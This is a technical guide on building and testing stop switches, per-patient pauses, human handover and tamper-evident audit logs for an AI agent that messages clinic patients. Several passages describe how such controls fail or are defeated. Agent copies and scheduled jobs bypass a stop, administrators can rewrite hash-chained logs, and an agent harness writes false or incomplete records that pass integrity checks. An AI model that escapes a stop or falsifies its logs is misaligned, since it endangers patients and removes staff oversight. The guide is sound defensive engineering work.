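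After its outage, Google decided that the program that had crashed should fail open, so that a failed quota check wouldn't block customers' requests. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, prefers to keep using the last good value. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* calls this "fail stale" and says that where no such value exists, the choice between open and closed depends on the service. Failing stale works well for settings that rarely change. It works poorly for a stop switch, because if the gate can't read the switch after the receptionist sets it to "stop", the last value it received will nearly always be "run".

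When the gate can't read the switch's setting, it can fail closed, which stops the agent, or fail open, which lets the agent keep running. Suppose the gate loses contact with the setting for one hour a month, and the clinic needs the switch once a year. Failing closed would stop the agent needlessly for twelve hours a year, while failing open would let the agent run through a real stop only if the stop fell in one of those hours. A month has about 730 hours, so the chance of that is about 1 in 730.

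The clinic's gate should fail closed for the agent's messages and keep letting staff messages through, even though these figures favour failing open. The calculation assumes that the two events are unrelated, but they may well have the same cause. An agent stuck in a loop can overload the database that holds the setting, and the gate then loses contact just when staff need the stop. He and Yu add that if the gate fails open, an attacker could defeat the stop by cutting the connection. The twelve hours of needless stops also do little harm, because they come one hour at a time over the year.

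### A permission that lapses

In He and Yu's prototype, a copy of the setting is valid for five seconds, and the program requests a new one every five seconds. If the request fails, the copy expires and the prototype rejects every action until the connection returns.

Kelly points out that people notice when this kind of design breaks, because the agent stops if its permission isn't constantly renewed. An ordinary kill switch can be broken for months without anyone finding out, because nobody uses it.

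The disadvantage is false stops. Polling every five seconds means 720 requests an hour. If one in a hundred fails, the permission lapses about seven times an hour. Each lapse delays only two or three messages by a few seconds, but if each also sets off an alert, staff will soon ignore the alerts. The clinic could let the permission lapse only after three failed requests in a row. If failures are independent, that happens once in a million requests, or about once every two months. However, the worst-case delay is then longer. If the connection breaks just as the receptionist presses the button, the gate keeps letting messages through for up to 15 seconds, and as many as 8 reminders go out. Real network failures tend to come in clusters, so false stops will happen more often than this estimate suggests, and the clinic should adjust the limit once it has some experience.

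The renewal also has to come from the switch rather than from the agent. Kelly describes a design in which the agent has to send a regular signal and is shut down if it misses one. This catches an agent that has crashed or lost its connection, but it would not have stopped the fasting mistake, because the clinic's agent was running normally and would have kept sending its signal.

A person can also renew the permission, say once an hour. If the clinic needs eight renewals a day and staff forget one in fifty, the agent stops needlessly about once every six working days. People who renew a permission every hour tend to do it without looking. Asking them to read one message from each new batch gives them something specific to check.

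### Routes that people forget

A fast and reliable stop still fails if messages can go out without passing a gate. The routes in the table are easy to overlook, mostly because they send messages without anyone having to do anything that day.

| Route | What can happen after 09:12 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs | A job that the agent set up yesterday starts at 10:00 and sends follow-up messages | Send the job's messages through the gate |
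| Retries | Some of the first 360 texts failed, and the sending program tries them again at 09:30 | Check the switch before every attempt, including repeats |
| Messages scheduled with the phone provider | The provider already has tomorrow's reminders and sends them at the agreed time | Keep messages in the clinic's own queue until they are due |
| A second copy of the agent | One copy stops and the other goes on writing to patients | Make every copy use the same setting and the same gate |
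| The vendor's own sending service | The booking system e-mails a confirmation whenever an appointment changes | Stop the booking changes, or have the vendor connect its service to the switch |

Messages scheduled with the provider are the riskiest of these because they have already passed the commit point, even if they aren't due to go out until tomorrow.

An agent often ends up with a second copy without anyone deciding to add one. In Belsky's scenario, the hosting service responds to heavy demand by starting three copies of the e-mail agent in two regions, so an operator who kills one leaves two still sending e-mail. Supervising software may also restart a killed copy because it can't distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash. Belsky, who is promoting a commercial product, notes that even a shared stop setting fails with copies that check it rarely or never.

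Some agents start other agents to do part of the work. Kelly cites advice from the software company Arize that the program running the agents should keep a list of them, because the model can't be relied on to keep track of every one it has started. Stopping the first agent while the agents it started keep running is usually a mistake.

A clinic can look for forgotten routes by comparing the phone provider's record of every text it received from the clinic's account in the past week with the gate's log of every text it let through. Any text in the provider's record but not in the gate's log took another route. The comparison doesn't cover texts that a vendor sends from its own account. To find those, a staff member can book an appointment as a patient, change it, cancel it, and note every message that arrives and who sent it.

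### A kill switch that caused an outage

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare used a kill switch and took down a large part of its own service. Engineers were raising a memory limit to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw, but an internal testing tool couldn't handle the higher limit (Cloudflare, 2025). The tool wasn't needed at the time and didn't affect customers, so the engineers turned it off.

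They followed the standard procedure and used a kill switch that had worked several times before, but they had never applied it to an "execute" rule, which starts another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule. The next piece of code, which had contained a mistake for years, then looked for the skipped rule's results, found none and failed.

The change had reached the whole network by 08:48, about a minute after the engineers made it, and automatic alerts followed at 08:50. Affected websites returned errors until 09:12. Their owners accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles.

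Something similar could easily happen at the clinic. The sending program uses a reference number from the provider to mark each reminder as sent, but it gets no number when the gate holds a text. If the program always expects one, it may crash on the first held message. Texts that staff write by hand then won't go out either, including the notice to the 40 waiting patients.

Cloudflare has since begun to introduce most configuration changes in stages, with automatic monitoring that reverses a change if it causes errors. A clinic can't stage a stop this way, because if a chain stopped its agent one branch at a time, ten minutes apart, the remaining branches would keep sending wrong reminders. It is safer to keep the stop simple and test it beforehand on every kind of action the agent can take. Texts, e-mails and booking changes can each be waiting in a queue, waiting for approval or due for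 another attempt, which makes nine cases to test. Some commercial products need more tests. According to Axios, the MuleSoft switch can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and a switch that works at one level may fail at another.

### Testing the switch under load

A useful test comes as close as possible to an ordinary morning. It uses the real queue, gate and phone provider at the normal rate of 30 messages a minute. Only the recipients are different: the messages go to the phones of staff who have agreed to take part. The test could run like this:

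1. Queue several hundred numbered test messages for the staff phones, open a few test conversations and start a booking change on a test appointment.
2. Let the system run for about a minute, then press the switch without timing it to the gate's polling.
3. Record when the button was pressed, when each gate adopted the new setting and how many messages left afterwards.
4. Set the switch back to "run" and repeat until there are 20 results.
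5. After the last stop, leave the switch on for longer than the longest retry interval, and check that nothing else arrives.

The count should come from the provider's records and the phones, since the gate's log can't show messages that bypassed the gate. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with eight constructed cases, only one of which was a complete stop. Under a rule that treated a stored notice as proof, all eight counted as complete. Requiring confirmation from every gateway reduced that to six. The only rule that classified all eight correctly also checked, over a fixed period, whether any forbidden action had taken effect, but the researchers designed it with these cases in mind. In their scheme, a late confirmation doesn't cancel a failure, so if a gate at the clinic lets ten reminders through and then confirms the stop, the trial has failed.

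The clinic should record both the typical delay and the worst, because an average of all 20 results would hide a single slow one. With polling every five seconds, the typical delay should be about two and a half seconds and the worst just under five. A result of nine seconds suggests that a request failed, and somebody should find out why before the next real stop.

Twenty successful trials are only weak evidence that the switch is reliable. A switch that fails 14% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all 20. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence takes about 60 successful trials. Twenty are enough to find gross faults, and the clinic can add the results of later tests as long as nothing important has changed in between.

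The test should also include deliberate faults: disconnecting the gate from the database, restarting the sending program while the switch is set to "stop", and starting a second copy of the agent. In each case, no message from the agent should go out once the permission has lapsed or the stop has reached the gate, but texts written by staff should still go out.

A successful test applies only to the software that was running that day. Kelly gives examples of changes that can break a switch without anyone seeing an error, such as a new login procedure that makes the command to withdraw credentials fail, or a framework update after which the stop no longer finds the agent's helpers. The clinic should repeat the test after every new release of the agent, the gate or the booking system. The vendor of a rented agent may install updates without announcing them, so a short monthly test is also sensible.

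### The stand-down drill

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that an organisation run a "stand-down drill" before giving agents access to any of its systems. Someone tells the agents to stand down, and the organisation then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer reach its systems. It has to test the agents while they are working together. The article's example is the attack on Hugging Face, where testing OpenAI's agents one at a time could have missed what they did as a group.

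The article is aimed mainly at national security and critical infrastructure, but the drill also makes sense for a clinic with several agents. If the reminder agent stops but the billing agent doesn't, the billing agent may continue a task the reminder agent gave it at 09:11 and text a patient about it.

The clinic's switch, as designed so far, would fail half of this drill because it leaves the agents' credentials working, and any other program that had them could read patient records. The clinic can accept this for an everyday stop, but it should then run the drill in two parts. In the first, a receptionist presses the switch and everyone checks that no agent sends, changes or starts anything. In the second, the person on duty uses the backups by withdrawing the agents' credentials and suspending the account with the phone provider. Someone then tries to open a test patient's record with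 the agents' login to confirm that it no longer works.

A drill also tests the staff. Cloudflare's engineers used the company's own products to get into its systems, so an outage could lock them out, and only a handful of people could use the emergency access. The company set up backup access for 18 important services and let more people use it. After exercises in small teams, it held a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026.

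A clinic can do the same on a much smaller scale. The manager picks a quiet hour and, without warning, hands a receptionist a printed reminder with a wrong instruction and starts a stopwatch. The receptionist has to find the button and press it, and a colleague has to begin reading the inbox. If the receptionist goes looking for someone to ask, or can't remember the login, the manager should fix that problem before paying for a faster gate.

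## Pausing one conversation and handing it to a person

When an agent keeps offering appointments to a patient who has asked three times for a nurse, staff need to pause only that conversation. The pause works better as a change of owner, because just silencing the agent doesn't settle who answers the patient instead. Each conversation has exactly one owner at a time, either the agent or the staff, and only the owner may write to the patient or change a booking in that conversation. Pausing the agent makes the staff the owner, and the pause ends when they hand the conversation back.

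### How a messaging platform passes ownership

Messenger, Meta's chat service, has a rule like this for businesses that connect several programs to one page. Meta's *Conversation Routing*, the successor to an older scheme called the handover protocol, uses the term "thread owner" for the program responsible for replying. Suppose a clinic connects its agent and also uses Meta's inbox, where staff write by hand. Ownership can then change in five ways:

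- The owner passes the conversation to another program, for instance because the patient wants a person.
- The owner releases it. The conversation is then idle, and only the default program, which the business chooses in its settings, may write.
- Another program takes it, if the business allows this. Meta's example is a customer-care program that steps in because a marketing bot is sending invalid responses.
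- Staff reply from the inbox, or move the conversation to its main folder, and the inbox becomes the owner.
- After 24 hours of inactivity, ownership expires and the conversation becomes idle. The owner can extend the period to as much as seven days.

A pause needs the third or fourth way, because a faulty agent may never pass or release anything.

Meta also rejects a message if another program controls the conversation, and its *Common Error Codes* lists an error for this case. So even if an agent hasn't registered the handover, it can't reply. But this protection requires the business to have chosen a default program. Otherwise, every connected program can answer the same message, and the command for taking control doesn't work.

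Whenever a program passes or takes a conversation, Meta sends a notice naming the old and new owners. When Meta's own AI agent hands over a conversation, Meta's *messaging_handovers Webhook Event Reference* says the receiving program should wait for this notice before replying. The program may receive copies of the patient's messages earlier, and replying to those would give the patient two answers.

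Meta doesn't offer that AI agent to health businesses, so a clinic would have to connect its own. The WhatsApp version still shows how a business can lose track of who owns a conversation. Passing or taking a conversation produces a notice, but releasing it doesn't, according to 360dialog's *Webhooks*. A business also can't look up the owner, according to 360dialog's *Known limitations*, so it has to work this out from the notices and from how messages arrive. A clinic should keep its own record of who owns each conversation instead of reconstructing it from a platform's notices.

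### Taking over without having to reply

With some products, staff may have to write to the customer to pause the agent. Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, stops responding after it escalates a conversation to a person, but a badly configured workflow can restart it when the customer next writes. Sher explains in *Deploy Fin AI Agent over chat* that staff then have to send a reply the customer can see, because an internal note doesn't stop Fin.

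In January, Riederer (2026) asked in *Automatically stop Fin when a conversation is assigned to an agent* for a button that also works on a phone and records who pressed it. Riederer later wrote that Fin had usually sent more nonsense by the time a reply was ready. In late September, another user in the same thread called the problem a blocker.

A second weakness of pausing by reply is that the system has to detect the reply. *Why Are My Flows Still Sending Even with Automation Pause Enabled* (ceoechoversedigitalmarketing, 2026) reports that automatic messages from Manychat, a message automation program, continued after staff had answered. Another user in the thread explained that Manychat registers only replies written in its own inbox, so an answer sent directly from Messenger doesn't trigger the pause. Manychat did not reply in the thread, so this may not be the whole explanation. The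 fault is plausible, though, and a clinic can easily test for it by answering a test patient from every program its staff use.

Written instructions don't reliably stop an agent from replying after a person has stepped in. In *Fin replying to team member* (2026), a user reports that Fin answered after colleagues had replied, although the user had instructed it not to.

The clinic's system should make staff the owner of the conversation when one of them presses a "take over" button, starts typing, or sends a message by any route. The button matters most because a nurse who sees the agent giving dangerous advice should be able to stop it without having to write anything first.

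### The rule for both levels

The agent may send only if the clinic-wide switch is set to "run" and the agent owns the conversation.

| Clinic-wide switch | Owner | May the agent send? | May staff send? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Agent | Yes | Yes, after taking over |
| Run | Staff (paused) | No | Yes |
| Stop | Agent | No | Yes, after taking over |
| Stop | Staff (paused) | No | Yes |

In the third row, nobody is answering the patient. All 40 conversations are in this row at 09:12, when they still belong to an agent that can no longer write. The clinic's safe state is meant for these patients. When a receptionist takes over a conversation, it moves to the fourth row.

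Suppose staff take over six of the 40 conversations during the stop. In one, the agent had confused two patients with the same name, and in the other five a nurse is waiting for an answer. When the manager sets the switch back to "run", the agent may write in the other 34 conversations but not in these six. The switch back means only that the general problem is over. Nobody has yet decided that the agent is fit to deal with the patient it mixed up, or that the nurse has finished.

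The system should store the stop switch separately from the pause marks on individual conversations, and the gate should check both before each message. If a developer instead stopped the agent by marking all 40 conversations as paused, removing the marks later would also release the six that were already paused. Any conversation that a patient started during the stop would have no mark, so the agent would answer it.

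Some products already offer both levels. Converso's *Human handover* describes one in which staff can remove the AI agent from a single chat or disable it for the whole workspace. To test such a product, the clinic can remove the agent from one test chat, disable it everywhere, enable it again, and then write to that chat as a patient. If the agent answers, the general restart has also ended the pause in that chat.

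### When a nurse and the agent answer at once

Imagine an ordinary afternoon with the switch set to "run":

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | A patient asks whether to take her blood-pressure tablet before tomorrow's test |
| 14:00:02 | The agent program asks the model for a reply |
| 14:00:06 | A nurse opens the conversation and starts typing |
| 14:00:09 | The model's reply is ready and tells the patient to take nothing |
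| 14:00:25 | The nurse sends her answer, which is to take the tablet with a little water |

If the program checks who owns the conversation only at 14:00:02, before the model starts writing, the patient gets both replies and has to guess which one to follow. The gate therefore has to check ownership again at 14:00:09, immediately before sending.

Even that fails if the nurse becomes the owner only when she sends her reply. At 14:00:09 the agent would still own the conversation, and the gate would let its message through. If she instead becomes the owner when she starts typing at 14:00:06, the gate holds the agent's reply and the patient receives only the nurse's.

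Polling every five seconds is fast enough for the clinic-wide switch, but here the gate might not detect the nurse's takeover until 14:00:11, two seconds too late. The gate should therefore check the conversation's owner in the database before each of the agent's messages.

If the model had finished at 14:00:05, its reply would have gone out before the nurse started typing. Her screen should show the reply immediately so that she can correct it in her own message.

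The held reply must not be sent later either. If the nurse hands the conversation back at 14:10, the agent owns it again, and a gate that checked only ownership would release the held reply, which contradicts hers. A version number prevents this, as it does for the switch. Say the agent wrote its reply under version 3. The nurse's takeover creates version 4 and the return creates version 5, and the gate keeps holding anything written under an earlier version. The agent program also has to give the model everything the nurse and the patient wrote during the takeover.

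The nurse needs context too. Macleitch (2026), in *How to Configure Human Handoff for Healthcare AI Agents*, compares the note "Patient requires assistance" with one that describes new dizziness since starting a medicine yesterday, lists what the agent has already asked, and gives the reason for the handover. A summary written by a model can leave out something important, so Macleitch wants staff to have the full transcript as well. (His company sells software for such handovers, but this advice applies to any product.)

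### When a patient uses text, phone and portal

A pause may stop applying when the conversation or task it is attached to is closed. According to Intercom's *Escalate to a human*, when Fin hands a conversation to a person, the system by default closes that conversation and opens a new one with a summary. A pause attached to the old conversation would not cover the new one. According to Twilio's *Leave and pause for conversations*, if a customer writes again after staff have closed their task, the system creates a new task but keeps the conversation's identifier and history. A pause would then stay in effect only if it were attached to the conversation rather than the task.

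Patients cause the same problem by changing channels. A man texts the clinic that he has felt dizzy since starting a new tablet. A nurse pauses the conversation to check his record. Meanwhile, he asks about the dizziness through the patient portal, the website where he sees his results. The system treats this as a new conversation, so the agent answers him.

Staff should therefore be able to pause by patient as well as by conversation. Pausing one conversation is enough when the problem is in that conversation, for example when the agent keeps misunderstanding a question about parking. The clinic should pause by patient whenever the reason concerns the person: a symptom, a complaint, a request to deal with a human, or doubt about who is writing. Staff in a hurry should choose the wider pause. Manychat already pauses by contact, stopping all automatic messages to that contact within Manychat.

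With this level added, the agent may send only if the switch is set to "run" and neither the patient nor the conversation is paused. Ending one pause leaves the other in place.

Pausing the agent for one patient also stops that patient's reminders, because the agent writes them. Staff need a list of paused patients with an appointment in the next few days, so that someone can remind them by hand.

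The other difficulty is knowing which messages belong to the same patient. A mother may use one phone number for two children, and a patient may write from a number the clinic has never seen. If two patients share a number, or the agent has mixed up two people with the same name, staff should pause both, because missing one could lead to conflicting medical advice, while an unnecessary pause only delays a reply about something minor. If a number matches nobody, staff can pause only that conversation until they find out who is writing.

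### Whether a pause should end by itself

Many products end a pause after a fixed time. Manychat's *How to pause all automations* explains that staff can pause a contact for one of six periods between 30 minutes and a day, or indefinitely. If they reply without setting a pause, it lasts about 30 minutes from their last message by default, according to a user who answered Morrison (2026) in *How to stop a specific chat conversation*. Other products wait for a person to act. The chatbot in Woztell's *How to Apply Thread Handover Control in Facebook Messenger* stays off until staff move the conversation to "Done".

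The case for a timer is that staff may forget to end a pause. If they pause 20 conversations a day and forget to end one in 20, then after a five-day week the agent is ignoring messages from five patients, and staff may believe it is answering them.

But a timer can bring the agent back in the middle of a nurse's work. Suppose she asks a patient to measure his blood pressure after an hour's rest and send her the figure. With a 30-minute timer, the figure goes to the agent, which took no part in her decision to ask for it. If a quarter of the 20 patients write again more than 30 minutes after the last staff message, this happens five times a day, compared with one forgotten pause. (Both proportions are assumptions, which a clinic can replace by counting for a week.)

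Software can also catch one of these mistakes more easily than the other. It can list every paused conversation and how long each patient has been waiting, but it can't detect whether the nurse has finished. A clinic's timer should therefore remind a person instead of restarting the agent. After 30 minutes without a staff message, the system could ask the nurse whether to keep the conversation or hand it back to the agent. If she doesn't answer, the conversation stays paused and the system asks a colleague.

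If somebody starts typing, sends nothing and leaves, the system can safely end the pause and return the conversation to the agent after five minutes, as long as nobody has pressed "take over" and no new message has arrived. A shoe shop could reasonably use Manychat's default for everything, since a wrong answer about delivery times does little harm and a customer who gets no answer may buy elsewhere.

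A clinic that uses Messenger also has to allow for Meta's own timer. If a nurse pauses a conversation on Friday afternoon and nobody writes over the weekend, her ownership of it will have expired by Monday. If the agent is the default program, Meta will then accept the agent's messages again. The clinic's gate has to keep the pause in force regardless of Meta's record.

### Live phone calls

If the clinic lets its agent answer the phone, pausing a call must transfer it to a person or end it properly. A caller who hears nothing for ten seconds assumes that the line has gone dead, so a call can't wait ten minutes the way a text conversation can.

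Amigo's *Runtime Safety* describes how staff using the company's healthcare agents can listen to a call, send the agent guidance, take over, and later hand the call back. Only users with certain roles can do this, so a clinic that buys such a product should give receptionists one of those roles. Amigo can also hold some of the agent's actions until a person approves them, but only in text conversations. An agent on the phone may therefore be able to change a booking that would have needed approval in a chat.

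If a staff member is free, they take over and the agent stops speaking. The agent program may already have generated the next few seconds of speech, so the stop has to discard that audio as well as halt the model.

If nobody is free, ordinary software can play a recorded message while it rings the staff phones. If nobody answers within 30 seconds, it plays a second recording that gives a callback time and an emergency number, then ends the call. It also adds the caller's number and the reason for the call to a list that a named person is responsible for.

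The clinic-wide switch does this to every call at once. With six callers on the line and two receptionists, at least four callers will hear the second recording. A clinic with many calls might let staff choose whether the switch interrupts callers immediately or lets each one finish a sentence, but the agent shouldn't continue a call just because ending it is inconvenient.

### A message about chest pain during a pause

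A nurse pauses the agent's conversation with a patient at 14:05 because of a booking mix-up. At 14:20, while the nurse is with someone else, the patient writes, "My chest has felt tight since lunch." The agent won't reply, just as it wouldn't after a clinic-wide stop, so the clinic needs another way to respond.

When a pause begins, the clinic should send the patient the same kind of notice as after a clinic-wide stop, so that he knows what to do before he writes. For example: "A member of our staff has taken over this conversation and will read your messages within 20 minutes. If you have chest pain or trouble breathing, call the emergency number now." Manychat sends no notice unless the business adds one. Macleitch advises giving a specific time that the clinic can keep, because a patient told only that his request has been escalated doesn't know whether to wait or seek help elsewhere.

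Every new message in a paused conversation should also alert somebody. Software can search for urgent words and move the messages that contain them to the top, but it shouldn't ignore the rest, because a search for "chest pain" would miss "my chest has felt tight". Amigo warns its customers not to assume that its platform will page a clinician automatically, so the clinic has to arrange the paging itself.

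An alert on a screen doesn't mean that anyone is dealing with it. Macleitch distinguishes delivering an alert from accepting responsibility for it, and recommends that an approved next step begin automatically if no qualified person accepts in time. For this clinic, the steps might be:

1. At once, the software repeats the emergency notice to the patient and alerts the nurse and the receptionists.
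2. After two minutes without anyone accepting, it rings the duty phone.
3. After five minutes, it alerts every clinician in the building, and the first to accept calls the patient.

The clinic's own clinicians should set these times. In *Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI* (2026), Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues also treat clear escalation paths and the ranking of alerts as safeguards for agents that deal with patients. Their framework is an unreviewed preprint based on the consensus of this group of experts from industry and clinical informatics.

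The conversation must never return to the agent when the time limit expires. The agent can't examine the patient, and its reply would make the message look answered in the staff's list.

A paused agent could still help without sending anything. On WhatsApp, 360dialog's customers receive copies of messages in conversations they don't control. A clinic could similarly let the agent read paused conversations and alert staff to possible emergencies. This might catch wording that a keyword list misses. The agent should only add alerts, since staff may have paused it because it misunderstood the patient.

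On Messenger, apps can write to a person only within 24 hours of that person's last message, so a clinic that finds Friday evening's message on Monday can no longer reply there and has to phone.

### When the patient replies STOP

When a patient replies STOP to a text message, many phone providers block further texts from the clinic's number to that patient. This block is separate from a pause on the agent, and staff can't reverse it. It lasts until the patient opts in again, even if the clinic sets its switch to "run" and ends every pause.

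Such a block usually applies to everything sent from that number, whether the agent or a nurse wrote it. A nurse who has taken over the conversation may therefore have to phone the patient. On Messenger, an opt-out can be narrower. After a user clicks "Stop these messages", Meta blocks marketing messages on that topic.

The sending program should not try again after the provider refuses a message. The clinic should also keep its own list of patients who have opted out, and the gate should check it, because a new phone provider may not have the old one's list.

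Some patients will reply STOP when they want something else, such as to cancel an appointment. Some messaging providers also treat CANCEL as an opt-out, so reminders shouldn't ask patients to cancel by replying with either word. If a patient with an appointment that week sends an opt-out word, a receptionist can call to ask what they meant.

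## Recording every change without deleting anything

A week after the fasting mistake, a patient complains that her wrong reminder arrived at 09:15, three minutes after the clinic says it stopped the agent. The switch may have failed, or her message may have already left when the receptionist pressed it. The clinic can find out only if its system recorded both the switch being changed and the setting the gate read when it let her message through.

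### What goes into a state record

The system writes a state record each time the switch or a pause changes. This is the one for 09:12:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 4,102 |
| Scope | Whole clinic |
| Old and new value | Run, stop |
| New version | 8 |
| Who | The receptionist, under her own login |
| Person or rule | Person |
| Time of the change | 09:12:01 |
| Time of recording | 09:12:01 |
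| Reason | Empty |

The reason is blank because the stop takes effect without one. At 09:14 the receptionist picks "wrong medical instruction" from a list, and the system adds it as entry 4,166, which refers back to entry 4,102. For a pause, the scope is a conversation number or a patient number.

When a rule stops the agent, such as the limit of 1,320 reminders for 1,200 appointments, the record should name the rule and its version. Otherwise, if the clinic later raises the margin from 10% to 20%, nobody will be able to tell from the record why 1,321 reminders caused a stop.

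HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* defines a format for such entries in health software, as part of FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. Every entry must give the type of event, the time of recording, at least one participant and the system that reported the event. (FHIR calls every participant an "agent", including people.) An entry can also mark which participant initiated the event, which helps when a locum phones the duty manager and asks her to press the switch. FHIR has no dedicated fields for the old value, the new value or the version, so a developer would add them as extra details. The format is worth the effort if the clinic's records system already collects such entries, but otherwise an ordinary database table is enough.

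### Why one on/off field is not enough

The simplest design stores "run" or "stop" in a single field and overwrites it with each change. Once the manager restarts the agent, the field reads "run", just as it did at 09:00, and the database has no record of the stop.

Software can add entries to an append-only log but can't change or remove them. To rebuild the current state, a program starts with the first state record and applies each change in order. The last record for the whole clinic gives the position of the switch, and the last record for a conversation gives its owner. The old values and version numbers can reveal missing entries. An entry is missing if version 9 comes right after version 7, or if a record gives "stop" as the old value when the previous record's new value was "run".

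The gate can still check a single field before each message instead of reading the whole log, as long as the software normally updates the field and the log in one transaction, meaning that the database makes both changes or neither. If the field and the log disagree, the gate should hold the agent's messages until someone finds out why.

Staff will sometimes record the wrong reason or pause the wrong patient's conversation. They correct the mistake by adding a new entry and leaving the original unchanged.

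### Which messages left before the stop

The gate adds its own entry for every message, recording the message number, whether the agent or a member of staff wrote it, the decision, and which versions of the switch and any pause the gate read. These are six of the entries from around 09:12. The entries omitted between them are all for other held reminders.

| Entry | Time | What happened | Switch version | Version for conversation 17 |
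|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,101 | 09:12:00 | The gate let reminder 360 through | 7 (run) | – |
| 4,102 | 09:12:01 | The receptionist set the switch to "stop" | 8 (stop) | – |
| 4,103 | 09:12:02 | The gate held reminder 361 | 8 (stop) | – |
| 4,107 | 09:12:09 | The gate held the agent's reply in conversation 17 | 8 (stop) | 1 (agent) |
| 4,124 | 09:12:41 | A nurse took over conversation 17 | 8 (stop) | 2 (staff) |
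| 4,140 | 09:13:11 | The gate let the nurse's reply through | 8 (stop) | 2 (staff) |

Reminder 360 carries version 7, which shows that the gate admitted it before the stop. Reminder 361 carries version 8 and was not sent. A message went out more than a minute after the stop, but entry 4,140 shows that a nurse wrote it.

The patient who complained was sent reminder 212. Its entry is timed 09:07:04 and carries version 7, and the phone provider's record shows that her phone was off until 09:15. The kill switch therefore worked, because the reminder was sent almost five minutes before anyone pressed it.

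In this example, the gate reads the switch and writes its entry in one transaction, so the entries are in the same order as the decisions. A gate that polls every five seconds works from a copy, and might let reminders 361 and 362 through at 09:12:02 and 09:12:04. The clinic couldn't tell from the times alone whether that gate was slow or broken, but it could tell from the version number in the entries. Version 7 would mean the new setting hadn't reached the gate yet, which is the normal propagation delay. Version 8 would mean the gate had received the stop and still let the reminders through, so somebody would have to repair it.

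An entry proves only that the gate admitted a message. To confirm that the message left, the clinic still needs the provider's record.

### A stop that the system cannot log

Suppose the disk that stores the log is full at 09:12. If the software can change the setting only when it also writes to the log, the stop will fail and the reminders will keep going out.

The stop should take effect even when the log is down. The program behind the button sets the field to "stop", creates version 8 and keeps the record in a local file until the log works again. If the log recovers at 09:26, the record gets the next free entry number and a mark that it was added late. It lists 09:12:01 as the time of the change and 09:26 as the time of recording, and HL7's format has a separate field for each. Anyone rebuilding the state has to follow the version numbers, because the entry numbers are no longer in chronological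 order.

A restart, by contrast, should take effect only after it has been logged. Otherwise the 840 held messages could go out with nobody answerable for the decision. For the same reason, the gate should hold the agent's messages when it can't write its own log entries. It should still let staff messages through and add their entries later.

This lets a saboteur disable the log and then stop the agent without an immediate record. But the stop would still create a new version number, and the missing state record for that version would show that someone had changed the switch.

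### Clocks that disagree and logins that staff share

If the phone provider's clock is 90 seconds fast, the provider records reminder 360 at 09:13:30. By the provider's times, the last 45 of the 360 reminders seem to have gone out after the stop. The clinic should therefore match the two records by message number and use the gate's version numbers to decide what came before the stop.

Within the clinic, the database should set the time on every entry, not the computer on the reception desk. HL7's *AuditEvent definitions* recommends a common time base such as UTC, with a time server to synchronise the machines' clocks. UTC also avoids ambiguity on the autumn night when local clocks go back and 01:30 happens twice.

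Another common problem is a shared login, such as a "front desk" account that three people use on a reception computer. The state record then shows only that somebody used that account. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an e-mail sent from an account that a person may also have used, so nobody can establish whether the agent sent it.

American clinics also have a legal reason to avoid shared logins. The security rules under HIPAA, the US law on health information, require a unique name or number for each user (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

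Even so, nobody should have to change logins before pressing the switch. If that takes 30 seconds, 15 more wrong reminders go out. The switch should work from the shared account, and the screen can then ask who pressed it. The record keeps the account and the name separate, because the system has verified only the account. A restart is less urgent, so it should require a personal login.

### Administrators who can edit the log

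"Append-only" usually means that the clinic's software offers no way to change an entry, but a database administrator can still change one directly. An embarrassed manager could, for example, have the administrator change the time of the stop from 09:12 to 09:10 to hide that staff took two minutes to press the switch after noticing the mistake.

Chained hashes can expose this. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different code. In Kodathala (2026), *aiAuthZ*, a prototype gateway for agents calculates the hash of each log entry like this:

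hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(hash of entry *n* − 1, number *n*, contents of entry *n*)

SHA-256 is a widely used method of calculating hashes. A checking program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first place where it breaks. If the manager's helper changes only the time in entry 4,102, the entry no longer matches its stored hash. If the helper recalculates that hash as well, entry 4,103 no longer matches, because its hash depends on the hash of entry 4,102.

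But an administrator with full access can also quickly recalculate every later hash, and the altered chain then passes the check. Kodathala notes that a complete rewrite is detectable only if someone has kept the newest hash outside the system. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that a log run by the same operator doesn't remove the need to trust that operator.

A simple way to keep an outside copy is for the system to e-mail each state record and its hash to the clinic's lawyer as soon as the switch changes, which will happen only a few times a year. Sending a hash once a day at midnight would be much weaker, since an administrator would have almost 15 hours to rewrite the record of the 09:12 stop. Trusted timestamping services do the same job more formally.

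The gate's entries also make the manager's change harder to hide. The entries for reminders 301 to 360 show version 7 and times after 09:10, which contradicts a stop at 09:10. To hide the change, the helper would have to falsify all 60 entries.

### What a perfect chain leaves out

An unbroken chain proves that nobody has changed the entries since the system calculated their hashes, provided there is an outside copy to compare it with. It doesn't prove that the entries were true or that the log is complete.

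In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's program, then made the program write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain still passed the check in all 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a more elaborate system of this kind and lists completeness among the things the system doesn't try to guarantee.

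Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a popular program for coding agents, as its developers released it. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent rejected some of the model's tool calls for technical reasons and left both the requests and the rejections out of the saved record.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. The researchers altered 115 records in one place each and asked readers to judge whether each record was genuine. One model flagged 49% of the altered records as altered, along with 5% of the genuine ones. A panel of people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers had deliberately made the alterations hard to notice, so readers would probably catch clumsier ones more often.

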